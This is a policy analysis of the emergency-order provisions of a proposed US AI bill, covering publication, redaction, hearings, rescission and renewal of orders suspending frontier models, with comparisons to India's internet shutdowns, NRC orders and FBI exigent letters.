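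Good methods may also not exist yet for some of the dangers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) closely reads the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and finds that it relies on evaluation methods nobody has developed. A Secretary facing a new kind of danger might have no method to publish, and forbidding an order until a test existed would be unwise. The Secretary could at least state in the finding that no established test covers the danger and describe what the department did instead.

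The department has decent reasons to keep some test material secret. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to fail them, and a set of questions about making a pathogen is itself dangerous. But the department could withhold the questions and publish the rest of the method: the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the tools and human help allowed, the comparison with other models, and the pass mark. It could also post a cryptographic hash of the questions in advance, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer with clearance could later use it to confirm that the department had not changed the questions to suit the case.

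### What the public would see

Section 8(h) requires the Secretary to publish each final order, each renewal, and each written determination that rescinds an order in whole or in part. A published final order would include the finding, because subsection (c) makes the finding part of the order. It would probably also include any technical assessment, because subsection (b) requires the Secretary to include the assessment with the finding.

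The list leaves out provisional orders, the written reasons for skipping notice, the decisions that follow hearings, and the Secretary's refusals to rescind, which the Secretary has to explain only to the developer. It also leaves out amendments, which the Secretary can use to add a model to an existing order, although a court might treat an amended final order as a final order. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes what Congress receives under Section 8 but does not mention publication.

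Section 8(h) also sets no deadline for publishing an order after the Secretary issues it, so a 90-day order could run its whole course before the text appeared. Even with immediate publication, the public would wait between ten days and six weeks for the first official document. The Secretary cannot issue a final order until the developer's ten days to request a hearing have passed or the hearing process has ended, and must issue it before the provisional order lapses on day 45. The same bill requires developers to post their audit reports conspicuously on a public website within 30 days, but section 8(h) does not specify where the Secretary must publish orders.

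The fictional docket below shows how these rules would apply to an 18-day provisional order. The department orders a developer to suspend a model on March 1, 2027, the developer repairs the safeguard, and the Secretary rescinds the order on March 19. The right-hand column lists what Section 8(h) would require the Secretary to publish.

| No. | Date (2027) | Entry | Must the Secretary publish it? |
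|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 26 | Note of a telephone call. A named official asked the developer to withdraw the model by Sunday evening and cited no legal authority. The developer asked for the test results. | No |
| 2 | February 28 | Referral from the developer's independent verification organization | No |
| 3 | March 1 | Provisional order, with its preliminary basis, restrictions and rescission criteria | No |
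| 4 | March 1 | Secretary's written reasons for giving no notice | No |
| 5 | March 3 | Letter sending the order to congressional committees | No |
| 6 | March 8 | Developer's test results and description of a new safeguard | No |
| 7 | March 9 | Developer's application for rescission | No |
| 8 | March 11 | Email in which an official asked the developer to hold back its next model for two weeks. The developer agreed. | No |
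| 9 | March 17 | Department's tests of the new safeguard, with the method | No |
| 10 | March 19 | Determination rescinding the order, with reasons | Yes |

Only the last of the ten entries has to become public. It must state the basis for the rescission, so it would probably reveal something about the original danger. But a reader could not compare it with the criteria in entry 3 or find out whether the urgency in entry 4 was real. Someone who found the rescission on the department's website would learn that the government had switched off a model for 18 days but would have to guess why.

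If the Secretary neither rescinded the order nor replaced it with a final one, it would lapse by April 15, and Section 8(h) would not require any publication. The bill forbids the Secretary to leave an order in place once the danger has passed. But the public could not tell whether an order had lapsed through neglect or because of doubts about the evidence, since neither would leave a public document. A Secretary embarrassed by a weak order would therefore have some reason to let it lapse without explanation.

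The drafters may have wanted to protect developers. A provisional order rests on a preliminary judgement that could be wrong, and publishing it would officially accuse a company of creating a catastrophic risk before it has had a hearing. Publication might also reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. These are good arguments for withholding details in the first days, but they become weaker once the order has ended. Users of a popular model will also have noticed its absence within minutes. Section 8 does not stop a developer from publishing an order it has received, so some provisional orders would become public anyway. But a company negotiating for its model's return may prefer to keep quiet, and one that publishes will choose what to emphasize.

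The bill could deal with most of this by requiring the Secretary to publish a redacted version of each provisional order within a few days of serving it, or at the latest when the order ends. Numbering the orders consecutively would also help, because if orders 4 and 6 are public, readers can tell that order 5 exists even if its entire text is secret.

### Demands that never become orders

Entries 1 and 8 would be the easiest to lose because they never take the form of an order. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report that the think tank also cites. A docket would have at least two entries for those twelve days, the request and the clearance, ideally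 with the reasons for each. The public knows of the request because OpenAI chose to mention it, and there would be no public record if another company agreed to a similar request and kept quiet.

Federal law already requires agencies to disclose some private contacts in formal hearings. If an interested outsider privately contacts the deciding official about the merits of the case, the agency must put the message on the public record, or a memorandum of it if the contact was oral. The rule for AI would cover requests from officials to developers. Whenever an official asks a developer to withhold, withdraw or change a model, the official would file a short note with the date, the names, the request, any legal authority or threat mentioned, and the developer's answer.

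Some officials would object that this makes candid conversation impossible. Developers call the government when they find something worrying, and they may call less often if every word is logged. The duty should therefore cover demands, while information that a company volunteers stays confidential. In a tense call, it will sometimes be hard to tell a question from a demand, and an official who wants to avoid the log can phrase a demand as a question. The developer should therefore be able to file its own note.

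### Record-keeping in the Center for AI Policy's bills

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 template relies more on explanations and reports to Congress than on a public file. Zvi goes through the bill section by section, and his account of its emergency powers lists what the President could order and for how long, but no docket. Several other provisions would leave a written record:

- The agency's head could bring a new rule into force without the usual waiting period, on a determination that delay would stand in the way of reducing or containing a major security risk. Congress would have to receive written notice of that determination.
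- If the agency left one of the bill's listed items out of its permit requirements, it would have to explain why.
- The agency would report to Congress every year, with statistics.

The first of these resembles Section 8's written reason for skipping notice, but it applies to general rules and goes to Congress instead of a developer. Annual statistics are useful for spotting trends, but perhaps one or two emergencies a year would produce few of them, and the statistics would not help anyone judge a particular order.

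Confidentiality can also silence insiders who think an agency is doing too little, though these debates usually focus on how it helps an agency escape scrutiny. Jules Robins, the reader whom Zvi quotes, complained that it could silence the proposed agency's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, whose job seems to include pressing the agency to be more careful.

The Center for AI Policy says the 2025 version sets out "specific procedures" for government intervention in an AI emergency. Before paying the compensation it promises, the government would need separate records showing who lost access, for how long, at what cost and through whose fault. A business customer with a claim would have a financial reason to demand those records, which most members of the public would not.

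### Redaction

Before publishing a document, the Secretary may redact it under Section 8(h) to protect the developer's trade secrets, cybersecurity or risk-prevention mechanisms, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other federal or state law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. A note reading "two paragraphs describing a method of bypassing the safeguards, withheld because the developer has not finished the repair" would satisfy this requirement.

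The bill holds developers to stricter rules when they redact their own reports.

| | Developer's own safety reports (Section 4) | Independent assessments (Section 5) | Secretary's orders (Section 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can be cut | What protects a listed interest | Only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect one | What protects a listed interest |
| Explanation of each cut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
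| Keeping the full text | Five years, with a copy to the Under Secretary | Five years | Nothing specific; general federal records law applies |
| Challenge to a cut | None specified | The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review, which the Under Secretary must finish within 30 days | None specified |

The Under Secretary may also write regulations on how developers justify their redactions, but not on how the Secretary does. The Secretary would therefore decide what to redact from an order and how much detail to give in explaining it, and no one is designated to challenge the redactions. Congress could easily fix this by following Section 5, which lets a state attorney general dispute redactions in a private assessor's report. It could let someone outside the department dispute redactions in an order, with a judge or an inspector general reading the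 full text.

In the meantime, a member of the public would have to use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The judge decides afresh whether the agency may withhold the document and can read it in private, and the agency must justify withholding it. This is a real check that would also cover provisional orders, but contested cases commonly take longer than the 45 days a provisional order can last, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

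The bill exempts from FOIA the assessment reports and supporting materials that go to the Under Secretary under Section 5. Developers must publish redacted versions of the regular assessments, which come at least every six months, but not of the supplemental reports that an assessor files when it discovers that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. Those supplemental reports are the most likely to lead to an emergency order, so the evidence that prompted an order could remain undisclosed even after the order became public.

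The case for secrecy is strongest when a document could serve as instructions for an attack. A finding that quotes the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would let any reader repeat the attack on that model, if the repair is incomplete, and perhaps on others with similar weaknesses. A list of vulnerable systems that the model found would also help attackers. Publishing these details does immediate harm and has little benefit, because citizens can judge whether the order was reasonable without knowing how to carry out the attack.

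Technical details usually need to be withheld only for a time, though. Security researchers have long given software makers time to fix flaws before publishing them. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the maker. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a repair. An order could likewise set a date for each technical redaction to expire unless the department explains why the danger continues. A few redactions would have to be permanent, because some flaws in AI models are hard to repair fully and a recipe for a pathogen never becomes safe.

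An order that exempts some users, like the June exemption for trusted partners, may include a list of their names. A government might want to keep the list secret because it would tell foreign spies whom to target. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the example is a fair test of a redaction rule because a secret list would hide such favouritism completely. Publishing the criteria for joining the list, and the number and type of organisations on it, would expose some of this favouritism with only a modest risk to security.

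The think tank also wants disclosure to be mandatory whichever legal authority the government uses. That would close a large gap, since Section 8(h) applies only to orders under Section 8. Under Section 8(h) alone, an official who restricted a model by private export-control letter, citing a reason other than catastrophic risk, would not have to publish anything.

### India's shutdown orders

India provides a large-scale test of a duty to publish emergency orders. Its national and state governments can suspend internet and telephone services in an area during a public emergency or for public safety. Rules from 2017 required a senior official, normally the home secretary, to give written reasons. A review committee then had five working days to record whether the order was lawful.

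In August 2019 the authorities cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in India's Supreme Court, but one of the first difficulties was that the challengers did not have the orders. The government produced only samples, arguing that there were many orders and that officials were changing them from day to day. The court rejected this excuse. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided in January 2020, it held that governments must publish such orders so that the people affected can challenge them, that suspending the internet indefinitely is unlawful, and that review committees must repeat their reviews at least every seven working days.

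Many states ignored the ruling on publication. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, examined the three years after the ruling in *"No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food"* (2023). They found that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once and that 11 of those 18 had not published their orders. Of the 127 shutdowns they counted, 54 were meant to prevent or respond to protests, and 37 were meant to stop cheating in examinations. It is hard to see how cheating amounts to a public emergency, so publishing that reason would have given anyone challenging the shutdown a strong argument.

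In December 2021 an Indian parliamentary committee on communications and information technology reported that neither the national telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept records of shutdowns in the states. It recommended a central database. After three years under a publication duty, there was no official total. Researchers assemble their own totals from press reports and local contacts, and these differ. Access Now, an international digital rights group, counted 299 shutdowns across India in the same three years. Its figure includes Jammu and Kashmir, which is not a state and had more shutdowns than anywhere else, and its methods differ in other ways.

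The review committees have not made up for the missing orders. A state's committee consists of its chief secretary and two other senior civil servants, who are close colleagues of the official who signed the order. In May 2020 the Supreme Court doubted that state officials alone could deal with all the issues in Jammu and Kashmir, so it set up a special committee that included the territory's chief secretary and two national officials, one of them the head of the home ministry. High-speed mobile internet did not return throughout the territory until February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began. The committees' conclusions were also hard to obtain. In 2024 the court had to tell the Jammu and Kashmir government that it should publish its review orders, though it could keep the deliberations private. The parliamentary committee had suggested that the review committees also include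 retired judges and other people from outside the government.

The danger is probably smaller for AI orders in the United States than it has been for shutdown orders in India. Dozens of Indian authorities can order a shutdown, sometimes for a single district and a single afternoon. Section 8 gives the power to one Secretary, who would use it rarely and against companies with good lawyers, so a missing order would be easier to notice. But the Indian court imposed its duty to publish without naming anyone to maintain a central list or check compliance, and Section 8(h) has the same weakness. New Indian rules in November 2024 included the duty and limited each order to 15 days, but they still leave publication largely to the authority that issues the order.

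### Comments that arrive after the decision

A docket can also collect what other people know. Hospitals that relied on a suspended model could describe the consequences, and independent researchers could report that they had failed to reproduce the flaw. American agencies have long issued some regulations without the usual prior notice and invited public comment afterward. To skip notice, an agency often has to find "good cause" and include a brief statement of its reasons in the rule, much as Section 8(e) would require for a provisional order.

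*Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010. A major rule is, roughly, one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. GAO's sample contained 123 major rules issued without a proposal. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of them and responded, with a follow-up rule or in some other way, on 51, or 41% of the whole sample.

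The agencies usually requested comments on these rules, although no law required them to. GAO found that when agencies responded to the comments, they often improved the rules, which suggests that the first versions contained mistakes that outsiders could see. But agencies did not respond to the comments they had requested on 26 major rules, which stayed in force. GAO recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond.

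A regulation can stay in force for years, so a late answer still has some value, but an answer that comes after a 45-day emergency order has ended helps only with the next order. Section 8 gives the developer a chance to be heard but creates no channel for customers or outside researchers. Congress could open the docket to them and require the Secretary to answer their main points in writing before renewing an order. The Secretary already has to make a new finding to renew an order, and the extra work would not delay the original shutdown.

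## Review inside the agency that issued the order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give a developer two ways to contest an emergency order within the Commerce Department. It could ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and it could apply to have any order withdrawn. The Commerce Secretary, who issued the order, would decide both requests.

### The hearing

Under subsection (j) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer has ten days after receiving a provisional order to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The Secretary can choose a hearing officer to conduct it. The order stays in force in the meantime.

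Only the developer can ask for a hearing, but an order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and works with the developer on the suspended activity, which could include a cloud company that hosts the model. They would risk the same penalties as the developer.

The Secretary must give the developer any technical assessment, any written reasons for skipping notice, and all the information the Secretary relied on for the order. This is far more than Anthropic says it received in June, when the government described its evidence only verbally. But the duty does not cover evidence the Secretary had but set aside. If one team of government testers got past a model's safeguards and a second team failed, a Secretary who relied on the first team's results could withhold the second team's, which the developer would most like to see. Criminal prosecutors have had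 to disclose evidence that favours the defence since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), and Congress could apply the same rule here.

The bill lets the Secretary put secrets in a classified annex when writing to Congress, but has no matching provision for classified evidence in hearings. Read literally, it would require the Secretary to show intelligence reports to a developer whose staff may lack security clearances. In practice, the department would probably show the reports only to cleared lawyers, or would avoid relying on them officially. If it avoided relying on them, the developer would be answering only part of the case against it. A duty to provide an unclassified summary would help.

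The bill also sets no deadline for handing over the evidence and gives the developer no express right to question the officials who tested its model. A developer that received a thousand pages of evidence the evening before the hearing would have little time to review them.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but its established meaning in nuclear regulation is enough trustworthy information for a reasonably cautious person to believe the charge, which is roughly what American police need for an arrest. If that meaning applied here, an order could survive a hearing even if the evidence as a whole suggested that the model was probably safe. Such a low standard is sensible on the first night of an emergency but harder to defend five weeks later, when both sides have had time to run proper tests.

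### Counting the days

A provisional order ends on the earliest of three dates: 45 days after the developer receives it, seven days after the Secretary decides a hearing application, or the day a final order replaces it. The table below shows the timeline for an order served on March 1, 2027, assuming the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide and does not issue a final order.

| | Developer applies on day 2 | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer does not apply |
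|---|---|---|---|
| Application | March 3 | March 11 | None |
| Latest date for a decision | April 2 (day 32) | April 10 (day 40) | None |
| Seven days after that | April 9 (day 39) | April 17 (day 47) | None |
| 45-day limit | April 15 | April 15 | April 15 |
| **Order lapses by** | **April 9** | **April 15** | **April 15** |
| Earliest final order | Once the Secretary decides | Once the Secretary decides | March 12 (day 11) |

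If the developer applies on day *d*, the order lapses by day *d* + 37 or day 45, whichever is earlier. Applying on the day of service moves the latest possible end date from day 45 to day 37, while applying on day 8 or later does not change it. The bill does not specify what an application must contain, so a developer has little reason to wait and could file a single page that day.

The seven-day rule gives the Secretary a reason to delay the decision. A Secretary who rejects the developer's case on day 12 has until day 19 to complete the full written finding for a final order. Waiting until day 32 to reject it allows 20 more days to work on the finding. Congress could remove this incentive by letting the order run until day *d* + 37 no matter how early the Secretary decides, subject to the same 45-day limit.

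The bill sets no penalty for missing the 30-day deadline. If the developer applied on March 3 and the Secretary had not answered by April 2, the seven-day clock would not start, and the order could run until April 15. The Secretary would gain six days by missing the deadline, but no more. The Secretary cannot issue a final order while the application is undecided or after the provisional order has lapsed, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A Secretary who stayed silent through April 15 would therefore lose the restriction altogether, which is a real sanction, though it takes effect 13 days after the deadline.

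A developer that wins its hearing might still have to wait for the order to end. The bill refers to orders "set aside, limited, or suspended" under subsection (j), so the Secretary can evidently end or narrow an order at this stage, but the bill does not expressly require this on the day of the decision. If the Secretary found the evidence inadequate and took no further step, the order would lapse a week later.

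There is no hearing on a final order or a renewal, even one based on evidence the department gathered after the first hearing. The developer can go to court at that stage, but generally not while the order is provisional. A developer with a strong legal case might therefore consider skipping the hearing, since applying for one would prevent a final order until the Secretary decided. But it could give up the hearing without getting to court any sooner, because the Secretary could still wait until April 15 to issue the final order.

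### Applying for rescission

Under the second route, in subsection (g), a developer can apply at any time while a provisional or final order is in effect to have all or part of it withdrawn. The Secretary must withdraw all or part of the order if the developer has met the criteria stated in it, or if lifting the restriction would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary has 14 days to grant or deny an application and must give the basis for any denial in writing.

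This is usually the better route for a developer that can repair its model. A developer that applies on March 3 should have an answer by March 17, while a hearing requested the same day could remain undecided until April 2. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. If Section 8 had applied and Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, the Secretary's decision would not have been due until 12 days after the controls ended.

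Rescission under subsection (g) is faster, but it does not provide for a hearing or access to the evidence. The subsection also does not assign the burden of proof, so the developer would presumably have to show that the danger had passed. The ground for rescission is wide enough to cover a model that was never dangerous, but a developer arguing this would want to see the Secretary's evidence first. It could file both applications and use what it learned at the hearing to support a later request for rescission.

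After one denial, the Secretary can summarily reject another application about the same order unless it rests substantially on new facts, or on facts that were not reasonably available before. Suppose a developer applies on March 3 with tests of a hastily built filter, and the Secretary refuses on March 17. If the developer applies again on March 20 with a better filter, it is entitled to a considered answer by April 3. The Secretary can summarily reject a second application that offers only better legal arguments about the same test results. This is a fair way to stop a company from filing every week, but a developer in a hurry can waste its best chance on weak evidence.

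The bill also sets no consequence for missing the 14-day deadline, and the delay could be longer here. A final order lasts 90 days, so a Secretary who ignored an application in the second week could leave the model offline for another two and a half months. Congress could send an unanswered application to another named official, who would have a few more days to decide. That would be safer than granting the application automatically, which could release a dangerous model because someone missed a deadline.

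### One official in every role

The Secretary would make the first judgement, sign the order, choose any hearing officer, decide the hearing, write the finding and rule on rescission. By the time of the hearing, the Secretary would already have declared that a company's product poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Admitting a month later that the evidence was thin would be embarrassing, and an honest official could easily read doubtful new results as confirmation. A hearing officer would not solve this problem, because under the bill the officer may conduct the hearing but the Secretary decides the outcome. The officer does not have to write a recommendation, so any disagreement with the Secretary might never become known.

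The Under Secretary for AI Security would be the official best placed to disagree with the Secretary, because the Under Secretary would receive developers' incident reports, audit reports and independent assessments. The Secretary must seek the Under Secretary's non-binding advice on provisional orders, findings and decisions on rescission, but need not seek it for the hearing.

One sentence in the bill's definitions section creates the Under Secretary's office and lets the Secretary appoint the holder. The President appoints other under secretaries of commerce, and the Senate confirms them. This one would have no fixed term and no special protection against dismissal, so an Under Secretary who objected too often could probably be replaced within a day.

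The bill also gives the office no budget beyond a limited power to charge fees, although the office would have 180 days to write most of the regulations. The earlier Great American AI Act draft gave most of these duties to CAISI, the department's existing testing group, and authorized $100 million a year for it for three years. Congress could still fund the new office through an ordinary spending bill. Without testers in the office, the Under Secretary would find it hard to challenge the Secretary's or the developer's view of a model.

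The strongest practical argument for giving all these roles to one person is speed. A Secretary who already knows the file and has seen the intelligence can act at two in the morning, when it would be difficult to assemble a panel. Concentrating the power also makes it clear who is responsible for a foolish order, whereas four participants could each blame the others.

American law generally allows an agency to review its own orders. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge the charges, because combining the two roles does not by itself prove bias. But in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court objected to patent judges making final decisions that no Senate-confirmed superior could review. A hearing officer with the power to bind the Secretary might face the same objection.

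These arguments are much stronger for the first order than for the hearing. Thirty days is long enough to involve a second person, and the model stays off while that person works. The Secretary could still make the final decision, and be accountable for it, after hearing from someone who had not helped build the case.

### How nuclear regulators test urgent orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials in the United States, has had rules for orders that take effect immediately since 1962. It can suspend a licence or ban a person from nuclear work before any hearing if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if someone broke the rules wilfully. The procedure, in *§ 2.202 Orders* of the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the same "adequate evidence" test as Section 8 but divides the work among more people.

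Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigate and normally issue the order. The recipient usually has 20 days to answer it and demand a full hearing, and can also ask for an early ruling that the order should not have taken effect at once. That request must include sworn statements or other evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The staff have five days to respond. The request goes to a presiding officer, often an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. The Commission draws each board's three members from a panel that includes lawyers, physicists and engineers.

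A board cannot pause the order while it considers the request. If the board upholds the order's immediate effect, its ruling on that point is final within the agency. If the board rules against the staff, the order stays in force until the commissioners who head the agency have acted, so only the staff get a second chance within the agency.

| | FRONTIER Act hearing | NRC challenge to immediate effect |
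|---|---|---|
| Who can bring it | The developer | The person or company under the order; others whom it harms can seek a full hearing |
| Usual time to apply | 10 days | 20 days |
| Who must produce evidence first | The Secretary | The challenger |
| Who must persuade | The Secretary | NRC staff |
| Right to the government's evidence | Everything the Secretary relied on | No power to demand documents at this stage |
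| Who decides | The Secretary | A presiding officer or board, then the commissioners if the staff lose |
| Time for a decision | 30 days | Generally 15 days |
| Full hearing afterwards | None | Yes |

Section 8 gives challengers more access to evidence. When the NRC revised its procedure in *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), two industry groups asked it to release the investigation report and all the evidence to anyone challenging an order. They also asked that rulings against the staff take effect immediately unless the commissioners suspended them. The agency declined both requests as beyond the scope of the revision, but confirmed that the staff must persuade the board.

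The most important difference is that the NRC provides a full hearing afterwards. "Adequate evidence" is a light test there because it only decides whether an order should apply until that hearing. Section 8 adopts the same test but provides no later hearing, so no one inside the Commerce Department would ever have to apply a stricter one.

A full hearing can come long after an order takes effect. In January 2006 the agency banned David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, from the industry for five years over false statements to regulators. The ban took effect immediately, and he did not challenge that. A licensing board ruled in his favour in August 2009, more than three and a half years into the ban, although by then a federal jury had convicted him over the statements.

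### A challenge that succeeded

No one seems to have published a count of these early challenges, so their success rate is unknown. One that clearly failed came from Safety Light Corporation, which held two licences for radioactive materials in Pennsylvania. NRC staff suspended the licences on December 10, 2004, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2005) rejected the company's challenge 45 days later. The clearest success was that of Joseph Shea, an executive at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company.

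On August 24, 2020, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) banned Shea from NRC-licensed work for five years, effective immediately. The *Order Prohibiting Involvement in NRC-Licensed Activities* (2020), signed by the director of the NRC's enforcement office, accused Shea of deliberately dismissing an employee, Beth Wetzel, partly because she had raised concerns that staff were afraid to speak up about safety. The enforcement office issued the order seven months after investigators finished their work in January, but considered it too urgent to delay for a hearing.

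The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In The Matter of Joseph Shea* (2020) records that Shea filed his challenge on September 22 and that the agency set up a separate board to hear it. He produced evidence that the Tennessee Valley Authority's lawyers and an internal review board had supported the dismissal. The enforcement staff called these reviews "window dressing" but offered no evidence for this, only telling the board what they would show later.

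The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled against the staff by two votes to one on November 3 (*Memorandum and Order*, 2020). The charge was deliberate misconduct, so the staff needed adequate evidence that Shea knew he was causing a violation. They had shown that he knew the rules and knew about Wetzel's complaints, but the majority thought this was not enough to show that he knew the dismissal was improper.

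Judge William Froehlich dissented because he thought his colleagues had asked for too much. The staff had submitted an investigation report based on sworn statements from more than 20 people, and he argued that the board should leave conflicting evidence for the full hearing. His argument is respectable at the NRC but would be much weaker under Section 8, where the developer has no later hearing.

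The commissioners upheld the majority on January 15, 2021. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the staff need adequate evidence for every element of a charge. The staff later withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct and related actions against two people, according to the Commission's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*. The internal review therefore changed the agency's actions well beyond the question of timing.

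The review was also slow. The board took 42 days to rule, against a usual target of about 15, and the commissioners took another 73. By the time Shea won, he had been under the ban for 144 days. If an AI developer waited as long, a 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final order would expire before it got a decision.

### Separating the roles

The Shea case suggests that review inside an agency can work if the reviewers did not help make the original decision. The Commerce Department could start by preventing the staff who gathered the evidence from privately advising the Secretary on the hearing. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires this kind of separation in formal hearings. However, the requirement exempts the agency's head, and it probably would not apply to Section 8 because the bill does not call for a formal hearing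 "on the record".

The hearing officer could come from another agency. Federal agencies lend one another administrative law judges, who specialize in conducting hearings and have some protection against dismissal. A judge may know little about language models, so two technical experts could sit with the judge, as scientists do on the nuclear boards. The FRONTIER Act already provides for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary on licensing private assessors. Congress could create similar panels for hearings and have members chosen by rotation, so that the Secretary could not pick a sympathetic group for each case.

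The officer could have 20 days to write a recommended decision, and the Secretary another ten to accept it or explain in writing why not. Both documents would go into the docket. This would fit inside the existing 30 days and leave the final decision with a Senate-confirmed official, which should avoid the *Arthrex* problem. A Secretary could still reject good advice, but would know that a judge might later read it.

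The main drawback is that the department would have to keep qualified people with security clearances available for a procedure it might use once a year. Some officials would also object that a recommendation against the Secretary would help the developer in court. It would, but an order that an informed and neutral reader found unconvincing ought to be harder to defend.

### The Center for AI Policy's bills

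The Center for AI Policy's announcement of its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) lists a dedicated government office and emergency powers among the bill's main policies. The center's 2025 announcement lists both again, along with permits based on independent private audits. Neither announcement describes how the office would review its own emergency orders.

The clearest internal check in the 2024 bill is the requirement, described by Green-Lowe, that the President approve an order after two months. This is review by a superior within the same branch of government. Unlike a Section 8 hearing, it does not require an application, so it would protect a small company that could not afford to contest the order. It would offer little protection if the President had asked for the order.

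### Inspectors general

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, an official who audits the agency and investigates misconduct there. Inspectors general report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can read internal records and interview staff, but they cannot overturn an order. Section 8 does not mention them, but existing law would let the Commerce Department's inspector general examine an emergency order.

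An inspector general's review usually comes too late to help the developer under the order, but it can cover what a hearing leaves out. A hearing concerns one order and the evidence the Secretary chose to rely on. An inspector general can read the emails from the week before the order, find test results that nobody mentioned, and compare the order with the department's treatment of rival companies.

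An investigation of the FBI shows what internal review can achieve. From 2003, FBI staff sent telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which cited an emergency, asked for customers' records immediately and often promised that a subpoena would follow. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that in many cases there had been no emergency, and that staff had often not requested the promised subpoenas. The FBI banned the letters that year. Courts had been given little reason to examine the letters, because the companies mostly complied and the customers did not know about them. Private letters to AI developers could escape attention in the same way.

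The FBI had been sending the letters for about four years before the report appeared. The inspector general also had to be willing to embarrass the department's leadership, and that willingness depends partly on job security.

On the evening of January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal that federal law required. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the President could give the required notice and then dismiss them again.

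The offices kept working because the career auditors and investigators remained. But an inspector general now has good reason to think that the notice rule offers little protection, and an inquiry into whether a Secretary used an emergency order to punish a company would be among the riskiest to open. Nobody can count the inquiries that inspectors general decide not to open. Other internal reviewers also risk dismissal. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the commissioners who sat on the Shea case, in June 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court ended the legal protection against dismissal that agency leaders like him had relied on.

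Congress can't easily protect an inspector general from dismissal, but it could give the inspector general less discretion over whether to investigate. Section 8 could require the Commerce inspector general to review every emergency order within, say, 90 days of its end, and to send Congress a report with an unclassified summary. The review would cover the evidence the department set aside and any informal demands that came before the order. The extra work would be modest, and an acting inspector general would have the same duty as a permanent one.

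## Expiry and renewal

An order with an expiry date ends on a known day unless the official makes a new decision to continue the restriction and gives reasons for it. Expiry doesn't depend on anyone choosing to start a review, whereas a hearing takes place only if the developer asks for one, and an inspector general may decide not to investigate.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed offline until Secretary Lutnick signed a second letter. If his first letter had expired after two weeks, he would have needed to sign something to keep the model off, and any reluctance to act would have ended the restriction instead of prolonging it. How much real review an expiry date produces depends on how hard it is to renew the restriction. If officials only have to put a new date on the previous document, they can renew it without reconsidering it.

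### Renewals under Section 8

Final orders under Section 8 last 90 days. Each renewal can last up to 90 days and requires the Secretary to make a new finding, based on current facts, before the existing period ends. Subsection (f) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets no limit on the number of renewals.

The table below assumes that the provisional order runs for its full 45 days and that the Secretary uses every day available afterwards. With *n* renewals, the longest possible suspension is 135 + 90*n* days.

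| Renewals | Full findings needed | Longest suspension | Latest end date for a model suspended on March 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 135 days | July 14, 2027 |
| One | 2 | 225 days | October 12, 2027 |
| Two | 3 | 315 days | January 10, 2028 |
| Four | 5 | 495 days | July 8, 2028 |

A model suspended for 16 months would probably have little commercial value when it returned, because competitors would have released better ones. The developer therefore has less reason to contest each successive renewal, although a long suspension deserves more scrutiny than a short one.

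Subsection (e) stops a Secretary from avoiding a full finding by issuing one provisional order after another. It allows a second provisional order against the same or similar activity only if the order rests on materially different facts. Suppose a provisional order suspends a model because a trick makes it write attack code for power grids, and the order lapses on April 15. The Secretary could not issue another on April 20 over the same trick, but could if testers had since got the model to help with a pathogen. If testers had only repeated the old trick and got somewhat more harmful results, lawyers could argue either way about whether the facts were materially different.

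The same rule makes it risky for the government to miss a deadline. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, so a Secretary who forgot to renew by July 14 could not issue another final order on July 15. The department would need a new provisional order, based on facts materially different from those of March. Evidence gathered since then might be enough. If it wasn't, a dangerous model could go back online because of the missed deadline.

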